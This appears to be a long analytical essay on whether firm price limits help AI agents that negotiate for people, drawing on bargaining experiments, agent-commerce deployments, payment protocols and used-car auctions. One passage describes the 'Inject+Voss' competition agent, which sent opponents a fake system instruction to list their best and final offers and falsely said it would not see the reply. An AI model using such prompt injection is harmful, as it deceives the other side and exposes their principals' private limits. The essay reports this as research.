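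More information made these limits clash. When the agents knew only who had the highest values and lowest costs, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse with the exact numbers. With every model, sellers asked for more above their costs, and with nine models, buyers offered less relative to their values. Failures were most common among the trades with the most to gain. This resembles the Nash demand game, in which both sides can know the surplus without knowing how much of it to claim.

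The same information could have the opposite effect when agents took turns. In the bargaining game with four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement 93.3% of the time when both sides knew the exact cost and value, and 70% when they knew only that a deal was possible. An agent that sees an excessive demand can choose between a poor deal and no deal, but two agents that submit final prices simultaneously can't adjust to each other. The comparison fits the theory that incompatible limits are most likely when both sides choose them without seeing each other's, but it isn't a clean test because the games also differed in the number of traders.

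### The missing experiment

None of these studies keeps the hard limit the same while varying only whether the other side can see it and whether one or both sides have one. Zhu and colleagues varied the budget but didn't control whether the seller knew it. In TERMS-Bench, the limits equal the principal's true break-even price, so they protect her without ruling out any deal she would want. Liang and Xu varied patience. The driving agents had only soft instructions.

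In the camera example, an experimenter could first let the agents accept any price their principals would accept. She could then give the seller's agent a floor of 80, the buyer's agent a ceiling of 60, or both. In half of the negotiations in each group, she would show the other side proof of the limit before the first offer. If the seller's average gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, rises with a visible floor but not with a hidden one, the floor works by commitment. If it rises equally with both, the floor is more likely to be changing how the seller's own agent bargains.

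A program outside the model would have to enforce the limits so that a model's disobedience didn't affect the results. In some negotiations, the agent's prompt should also omit the limit, because Zhu and colleagues' buyers seem to have treated a generous budget as permission to spend it. The experimenter would also need to use the same models in every group. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between companies' flagship models, swapping which model bought and which sold changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. An increase in failed deals should be easy to detect, since most recent models close at least 95% of feasible deals without such limits.

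The nearest existing evidence comes from a bargaining game in which Erdogan and colleagues showed or hid the seller's true cost and the buyer's true value. In the two-message version, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. When GPT-5.1 was the buyer and made the offer, sellers got 27.4% of the surplus in completed deals if the buyer knew only that a deal was possible, and 0.4% if both sides knew the exact figures. In the second case, the buyer offered almost exactly the lowest price the seller could accept without a loss.

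A buyer this precise might also pay just above a visible floor. If it treated a floor of 85 for the camera like a cost of 85, the seller would gain about 45, because her true cost is 40. If it had responded to her true cost instead, she would have gained almost nothing. But the buyer might respond differently to a floor, because the seller chose it to get a better price. Some people give up money to punish demands they think are unfair, and Erdogan and colleagues' results don't show whether AI agents would do the same.

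They did vary who received the exact figures. With two messages and the seller making the offer, all ten models earned more as sellers when only the seller knew the figures than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, knowing the figures didn't help the seller with nine of the ten models. Knowing the other side's break-even price helps an agent that still has an offer to make. By the same logic, a seller's price floor that the buyer can see should matter most when the buyer makes the last offer, so an experiment on limits would have to vary who makes that offer.

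## How hard a line people give their AI delegates

Researchers wrote the agents' mandates in the simulations above. But a delegation race can occur only if principals choose hard lines themselves, so it matters what people ask for when an agent will bargain for them.

### Generous proposers and firm responders

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, compared people who bargained directly with people who programmed a computer agent to do it. In their ultimatum games, the agent had no discretion and did exactly what its principal had specified.

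In one experiment, 197 people acted as proposers and divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. Each played an ultimatum game and an "impunity game", in which a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. Averaged over both games, people offered 7.2 tickets through an agent and 6.4 directly.

In another experiment, 198 people played the same games as responders. Those with an agent marked "accept" or "reject" for every possible offer before the game began, which sets a hard limit if they reject everything below a certain number. The offer they received was always 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, like offering the seller 46 to 49 in the camera sale. People who programmed an agent accepted 39% of these offers, while people who decided on the spot accepted 62%.

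Programming an agent therefore made people more generous as proposers but tougher as responders. Both changes fit a stronger attachment to an even split. A seller who wants an even split might raise her floor from 40 towards the midpoint of 70, but would have no reason to go beyond it. If the buyer lowered his ceiling towards 70 for the same reason, their limits would still be compatible, as long as both knew what the camera was worth to each of them. If they were instead racing to set the harder limit, they would go past 70.

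The acceptance rates say less about real bargaining than they seem to, because half of them come from the impunity game, where a refusal costs the proposer nothing. But de Melo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic negotiation. They had 96 people sell a batch of mobile phones to a buyer, settling the price, the warranty and the length of the financing contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller. The buyer was really a fixed script, and over six rounds its offers rose only from 30 points to 140. People who had taught an agent how to respond to sample offers did the following:

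| | Through an agent | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a deal | 23% | 44% |
| Average reduction in demand during the talks | 80 points | 266 points |
| Average final demand | 484 points | 307 points |

Sellers who failed to reach a deal got nothing, so those with agents probably earned less than those who bargained for themselves. But the buyer was a script that made the same offers however firm the seller was. So although people gave their agents a harder line than they took themselves, the experiment can't show whether that line would have won better offers from a buyer who was able to concede.

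### Deciding before the offer arrives

People with agents may accept fewer poor offers mainly because they decide in advance. In a further experiment with 300 responders, de Melo and colleagues added a group who had no agent but also decided in advance which offers to accept. This group accepted 46% of the poor offers, compared with 45% for people with agents and 60% for people who decided on the spot.

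Economists call this way of collecting decisions the strategy method. de Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ultimatum games in which the method led people to offer more and to reject unfair offers more often. They think people who have to plan for every possible offer look for a rule to keep their answers consistent, and use fairness as that rule. The Jena students who responded to offers also set their minimums in advance in every version of the game, so they may have set them higher than what they would have insisted on in conversation.

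The same three researchers had proposed a different explanation in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, a 2016 report on the experiment with proposers. They suggested that people see an agent as a lasting representative and worry about how its behaviour will reflect on them. The later result counts against this, since people who decided in advance without an agent had no representative to worry about.

Another explanation is that deciding in advance reduces temptation. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* reports that people program self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they would be at the wheel, because programming makes the selfish short-term reward less salient. Similarly, a responder may find three tickets easier to refuse when she is filling in a form than when they are in front of her.

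If so, these experiments also give a rough measure of how many people would abandon a limit if they could. Acceptance of poor offers was 15 to 23 percentage points higher when people decided on the spot. A similar share of principals might set a firm minimum and then lower it when the agent reports a final offer. A buyer who expected this would have less reason to meet the limit, as in the example of the camera seller who can edit her floor.

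The effect doesn't appear in every game. De Melo and colleagues mention a study by Brandts and Charness in which deciding in advance made no difference in a prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, the game principals face when they choose between loose and firm mandates. Some studies of people who program agents found no difference from direct play, and others found that people made their agents less fair.

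How much a principal values other people's payoffs seems to affect her offer more than whether she uses an agent. Before the 2016 report's experiment, proposers answered a questionnaire that measured this. Those classed as cooperative, about 60% of the sample, offered 8.0 tickets on average, and the rest offered 5.4. This gap of 2.6 tickets is about three times the difference between offers made through an agent and direct offers. The gap didn't differ significantly between agent and direct offers, so a selfish principal is likely to have a selfish agent.

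### Agents that nobody can correct

People can also use an agent to commit themselves to giving. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied 460 people in groups of four. The groups played a public-goods game, in which members pay into a common fund rather than bargain over a price.

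Each person started with 40 coins and could pay up to 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 80, everyone kept their remaining coins. If it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing them. If all four people paid 20, each kept 20 for certain. If nobody paid, each had a 50% chance of keeping all 40, which is also worth 20 on average.

In some groups, members chose their own payments every round. In others, each member programmed an agent that could respond to the other members' payments and to the size of the fund. Members couldn't change their agents during the game, but they could reprogram them for a surprise second game.

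When the only possible payments were 0, 2 and 4 coins, groups with agents paid in more than groups without. Groups with agents averaged 91.8 coins in the first game, more than they needed, and 79.9 in the second, so people don't seem to have used the chance to reprogram their agents to stop contributing. By contrast, when groups without agents failed in the first game because some members paid too little, they tended to give up on the fund in the second.

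But the extra money didn't make the groups with agents more successful. When payments of 1 and 3 coins were also possible, they paid in no more than the other groups and reached the target significantly less often. In each game, 91% of the groups without agents succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues attributed the failures to small errors in the agents' rules. People playing for themselves could see in the last few rounds that the fund was slightly short and make up the difference, but people with agents couldn't intervene.

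If two principals give their agents slightly incompatible price limits and neither can step in, the sale can fail even if neither is greedy.

### Dominant and warm prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied what people write when they can instruct their agents however they like. In their competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then conducted 180,098 negotiations. Some agents haggled over the price of a table or a chair, while others settled several issues at once, as landlord and tenant or as recruiter and job candidate. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

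Another model, GPT-4.5, scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for dominance, meaning how assertive, firm or forceful it told the agent to be, and separately for warmth, meaning how friendly and understanding. A prompt could score highly on both. The table shows how the scores related to the results:

| | More dominant prompts | Warmer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Own gain when haggling over a price, with failures counted as zero | Higher | Higher |
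| Own gain when settling several issues, with failures included | No significant effect | Higher |
| Own gain when settling several issues, agreed deals only | Higher | Lower |

Warm agents did well by reaching more deals rather than by getting better terms. Dominant agents got better terms but lost some of that advantage when talks failed. The link between dominance and failed talks may be weak, because Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominance significantly affected only the value an agent claimed.

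In the row on haggling, which matters most for price limits, more dominant agents gained more even when failures counted as zero. So a principal who cared only about the price of her chair seems to have had a reason to write a dominant prompt.

That is not enough to show a race. In the camera sale with limits that always hold, a firm seller gains 45 from a loose buyer and nothing from a firm one, while a loose seller gains 30 from a loose buyer and 15 from a firm one. If three-quarters of buyers are loose, firm sellers average 33.75 and loose ones 26.25. Firm sellers do better in this market, but the game is still chicken, because a seller who knew that her buyer was firm would choose to be loose. Vaccaro and colleagues related each agent's results to its own prompt but not to its opponent's, so we can't tell from their figures whether the game is chicken or a race. The people who wrote dominant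 prompts may also have written better instructions in other ways.

Many participants assumed that a ruthless bot would do best, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT's business school. One participant named their agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it that "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

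The competition's prompts are poor evidence of how hard a line people would choose for themselves. It judged agents on their own gain, the joint gain, the impression they left on the other agent and how quickly they finished. A participant who wanted to win had to care about all four, but someone selling a camera to a stranger may care only about the price.

These were also soft instructions, which an agent could abandon to save a deal. The model matters too, since GPT-4o-mini closed far fewer of the feasible deals in TERMS-Bench than the other models. Models have become much better at negotiating since then. In *PieArena* (2026), a test based on a business-school course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students. If newer agents are less likely to walk away from a tough opponent, dominance may have less of a downside than it did in the competition, which would make it more tempting.

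One of the agents that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", relied on a trick rather than toughness. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answer. A seller with a protective floor of 45 could lose a lot this way, because a buyer who learns the figure has no reason to offer more. A check outside the model would still block a sale at 44, but it would allow the camera to sell for 45.

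### People prefer to keep a veto

A principal who wants her agent's limit to bind her has to let the agent act without her, and many people don't like doing so. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so some trades made both sides better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

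- An Advisor suggested an offer, which the player could use, change or ignore.
- A Coach commented on an offer that the player had drafted.
- A Delegate made the decision for the player.

Players could also choose to play any turn without help. The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of players, while only 19% preferred the Delegate. Yet only the Delegate significantly raised a group's total gain. Zhu and colleagues report only suggestive evidence that individual users gained from delegating.

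The model's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own in all three games. But players who used the model as an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to the kinds of trade people usually make. Delegates also raised the surplus of unassisted players by 21.6%, because those players received better offers.

Nobody in this experiment could tell the Delegate to be tough, so the gains aren't evidence that tough delegates would help anyone. The players' preferences are more relevant to hard limits. They liked to keep the final say, as did the responders in Chen and colleagues' experiment, most of whom chose penalties too small to make their minimums fully credible. A veto lets a principal make a sale that her agent's floor would have blocked, but it weakens the floor just as being able to edit the floor does.

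### Whether people give way to an AI

If the other side is a person, a limit raises the price only if that person gives way to a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in Osaka to test how people bargain with a machine. Two players took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, with up to three offers in total. Each rejection cut the value of a later deal by 40% for the first player and 60% for the second. In theory, selfish players agree on the first offer, which gives the second player 16 points.

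Some participants bargained with another person and some with an agent based on GPT. In a third group, the agent's earnings could also affect another participant's payment, which made it more like a delegate with a principal.

People offered less to the AI than to another person, and this didn't change significantly when another participant might benefit from the AI's earnings. As responders, they were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person. When another participant might benefit, they were significantly more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI, and agreements came sooner.

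A software delegate may therefore gain something from having a visible principal. Unlike some human delegates, it has no fee to lose, but a buyer might sympathize with the person it represents. However, de Melo and colleagues found no such advantage over human proposers, as their responders accepted 52% of poor offers from agents representing someone else and 50% of those from people.

Proposers did offer less to agents, as in Osaka. They gave 6.3 tickets to an agent representing another person and 7.3 to a person playing directly. The gap was about the same in the impunity game, where a refusal couldn't hurt them, which suggests that they cared less about the person behind the agent rather than that they expected the agent to settle for less. A visible floor might still work on such proposers, since they would have a selfish reason to meet it. A hidden floor is riskier, because lower offers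 are more likely to fall below it.

In a repeated ultimatum game described by Fu and colleagues, people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people. In another study, many responders preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. When human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers, the results were mostly similar to those of negotiations between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not messages.

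### Neither a race nor clear restraint

None of these studies let people give an agent a limit that the other side could see and nobody could break. The responders' accept-or-reject rules in de Melo and colleagues' games came closest, but there is no sign that the other side saw them, and the poor offers were fixed in advance. The competition's prompts were neither visible nor binding, and in Osaka the researchers supplied the agent.

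A race would also need an opponent who can respond to a hard limit by setting a harder one. In de Melo and colleagues' experiments the opponent was a script, so people had nobody to race against. They might care less about an even split if they kept meeting agents with tougher limits. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who interact with an artificial agent may change which negotiating tactics they endorse for their representatives, often dramatically. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review by Han, Leibo and colleagues, still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative as an open question.

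The lessons people draw from their results may matter more than their first choices. The firm owners in Huck and colleagues' experiment avoided a race towards aggressive contracts because those contracts lost them money. In the negotiation competition, agents prompted to be dominant earned more when haggling over a price, even counting failed talks. Principals who learn from results like the competition's would take harder lines over time, at least until they met enough opponents who had done the same.

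## Limits in markets where automated agents already bargain

In theory, a limit wins a better price only if the other side knows about it and the principal can't easily lift it. Whether either condition holds in a working market depends on which limits the software lets a principal set, who can see them, and who can change them once bargaining has begun.

### An office market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into prompts and gave each person $100 to spend. The agents then listed more than 500 items in a Slack channel, haggled there, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

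Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and people exchanged goods according to only one run. In two runs, including that one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The four runs produced 782 sales at a median price of $12.

In Anthropic's experiment, sellers had a minimum price as well as an asking price. These minimums were probably not hard limits, because Anthropic describes putting the interview answers into prompts but mentions no software that would have blocked a sale below the minimum. It also describes no way for an agent to prove its minimum to a buyer. But nobody could change a minimum during the talks, because the agents never consulted their principals and deals needed no approval. Anthropic says agents shouldn't work this way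 outside an experiment, so ordinary users will probably be able to step in.

Some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, including one who told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify the aggressive instructions in the interviews and found that they had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what the seller got or what the buyer paid.

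The experiment had only 69 people, so it is weak evidence that aggression makes no difference. Anthropic's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in price between aggressive buyers and other buyers, from about $3.40 less to about $4.50 more. Having Opus instead of Haiku saved a buyer $2.45, and aggressive instructions could have saved just as much without the experiment detecting it. For the chance of selling an item, the interval runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 points higher.

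The result for sellers is also hard to apply to price limits. The items aggressive sellers sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also stated asking prices about $26 higher. Anthropic attributes almost all of the $6 to the higher asking prices. Its adjusted estimate is based on how far each sale price rose from the seller's minimum towards her asking price.

This measure can't detect a gain from a higher minimum. Suppose one camera seller has a minimum of 50 and asks for 90, while another has a minimum of 70 and asks for 110. If the first sells for 70 and the second for 90, both got halfway from their minimum to their asking price, but the second received 20 more. The second seller may have had a better camera, or the higher minimum may have kept that seller's agent from conceding. Anthropic didn't assign minimums at random, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is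 right.

Sellers also had several potential buyers. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents showed interest, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Competition between buyers can raise a price whether or not the seller has a floor. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so people trading with strangers might set harder limits.

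People with a weaker agent didn't seem to notice that it cost them money. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. This is another reason principals may learn little from experience about whether a hard line benefits them.

### Software that negotiates with suppliers

Large companies already use negotiating software to buy from suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart uses AI agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers over "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases that make up a minor part of a firm's spending. The source is Pactum's own website. Other large buyers, including Boeing and BP, use similar services from other companies. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace, a system called FishBargain haggles for individual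 sellers, much like the camera seller's agent.

This account doesn't cover what range of terms Walmart lets the software accept, whether suppliers know that range, or how many of them agree. The number who agree would be weak evidence about the range, because a small supplier might accept Walmart's terms mainly to keep a large customer.

Liang and Xu list the controls that companies usually place on such agents, including approval rules, databases for checking costs, procedures for referring cases to a person and a final human sign-off. An approval rule can work as a hard limit, but a referral procedure gives the company an easy way to lift it. A supplier who knows about the procedure has a reason to hold out for a manager's decision, just as a buyer has a reason to hold out when the camera seller can change her minimum price.

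### How a signed spending limit works

Payment companies are developing a stricter kind of limit. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. More than 60 firms supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised.

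AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent may spend up to $200 on a pair of shoes while the user is away. The purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate sets the $200 ceiling.
2. A screen that the AI model doesn't control shows both mandates to the user. He confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use it.
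3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs an order at that price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for this exact order and one for this exact payment.
5. The agent sends both payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks that $199 is within the ceiling and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the user approved this shop and these shoes.
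7. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandates before the payment goes through.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires conventional program code, rather than an AI model, to carry out these checks. It assumes that outsiders can't be stopped from planting instructions in what an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The ceiling is therefore a hard limit enforced outside the model, as Baracaldo recommends. It caps the user's loss but doesn't get him a good price.

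The protocol carries limits only for buyers. A shop that wants a lowest price has to enforce it in its own systems.

### What the shop can see

The shop receives the checkout mandate, which doesn't contain the price ceiling. The ceiling is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network.

The agent also has to hide any part of a mandate that isn't relevant to the order. If the user approved five shops, each shop learns only that it was approved, and the signing software can add decoy entries to disguise how many shops were on the list. This hides the user's alternatives, which affect how much the user would pay that shop.

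A shop can sometimes learn the ceiling. It may act as its own payment processor or credential provider, and the token that carries the payment mandates to the processor passes through the shop. By then the shop has already signed an order at a fixed price, so learning the ceiling would help it more in the next sale than in this one. The agent could also reveal its budget to the shop, as many buyers' agents did in Zhu and colleagues' simulations.

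A ceiling can also cover a series of payments, such as monthly payments for a year with a fixed total. The amount left for each purchase then depends on what the agent has already spent, so even a shop that knew the total couldn't be sure of the agent's limit.

All this protects a user who wants to keep his ceiling secret. A user who wanted to use his ceiling to win a concession would have to show it. Suppose the buyer's agent shows the camera seller a signed ceiling of 55. The signature proves that the agent may spend up to 55, but it doesn't prove that the agent can't spend more. An agent can hold several mandates and choose one that fits the order, so it might have another with a ceiling of 90.

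### Whether the user can raise it

The user can also authorise a higher price after the talks have begun. If the credential provider or the shop rejects a mandate, it returns a signed receipt with an error, and the agent may then present a new mandate. Either of them can also bring the user back to approve a particular order, and he can then accept a price above the old ceiling. According to the documentation, shops may need this option when they aren't sure they can supply what the user asked for. But a shop would have another reason to use it if it suspected that the agent's ceiling was low.

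The documentation recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the example mandate lasts an hour. Expiry ends the agent's authority to buy, but it doesn't make the ceiling any firmer, because the user can still pay any price.

An AP2 ceiling meets neither of Schelling's main conditions, because the shop normally can't see it and the buyer can easily replace it. In theory, it should therefore have little effect on the shop's price, although it may still block a sale if the user doesn't respond in time.

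The card networks' schemes are similar. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body taking over AP2's standardisation, and its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes Verifiable Intent as a signed record of the user's constraints that gives shops and card issuers different views. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* promises that the parties need to share only the minimum necessary information. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that shops still see enough to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

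Visa describes a system, still in development, in which an agent shops under a user's instructions. An example instruction in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) includes "My purchase limit is $150". When the agent requests payment details for a specific amount and shop, Visa checks the request against the user's instructions, and later checks the shop's charge against the request. Here too, the limit restricts the agent, but the user can raise it, because users can change or cancel their instructions.

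### What an Agent Card discloses

Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents, lets each side learn something about the other's agent. Ao and Wu explain that every agent must provide an "Agent Card" with information such as its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. They note that the card doesn't yet certify any constraint on the agent's behaviour. Two sellers' agents with price floors of 45 and 85 could therefore have identical cards.

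A card might still affect the price if it helps the other side work out which model it faces. Ao and Wu add that models have recognisable writing styles, which can reveal which model is bargaining even without a card. When Liang and Xu had flagship models from different companies bargain with each other, Alibaba's kept 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Google's kept 48%. A buyer who recognised Alibaba's model might hold out for a lower price, even if he knew nothing about the seller's floor.

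### Secret reserve prices for used cars

People have long bargained after setting secret limits, and American wholesale used-car auctions give an idea of how much trade can be lost. Larsen (2014) studied these auctions, where car dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks, in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*. Each car has a secret reserve price and sells if the bidding reaches it. More than two-thirds of the time it doesn't, and the seller and the highest bidder then take turns making offers, with the auction price as the first offer.

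Larsen had data on about 265,000 of these negotiations, including those that failed. To find out which failed negotiations could have ended in a sale that benefited both sides, he needed to know how much each side valued the car. He estimated buyers' values from their bids. Sellers' responses to the auction price gave him only upper and lower bounds on their values, so his results are ranges.

About 35% of negotiations ended without a sale. In 17–24% of all negotiations, there was no sale even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These failures cost the two sides 12–23% of the total they could have gained.

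Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under general conditions, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when neither side knows the other's value. But Larsen calculates that this unavoidable loss would have been only $9 to $77 per car under the best possible procedure. Actual bargaining lost another $377 to $1,123 per car sold by dealers, and another $223 to $834 per car sold by large institutions.

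AI agents reached agreement far more often in Liang and Xu's simulations, in 98.9% of negotiations. But a profitable deal was always possible in those simulations, and the prompts described how both sides' payoffs worked, while the car traders had to discover whether a deal was possible.

Larsen's figures don't measure the harm done by secret reserves. Every negotiation he studied began because the bidding fell short of a reserve, so he had no comparison group of sellers without one. He also suggests other possible causes. The traders may have settled into a wasteful way of bargaining, alternating offers may be a poor procedure, or the ideal procedure may be too complicated for any real market to use.

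The reserve only determines whether the car sells automatically, so it also isn't a hard limit once bargaining begins. If the camera seller had a reserve of 85 and the bidding stopped at 70, she could still take the 70. The car traders therefore lost all these sales even though both sides were free to agree on any price. If each seller had used a delegate that couldn't go below the reserve, every car that sold for less would also have gone unsold, unless the buyer was willing to pay more.
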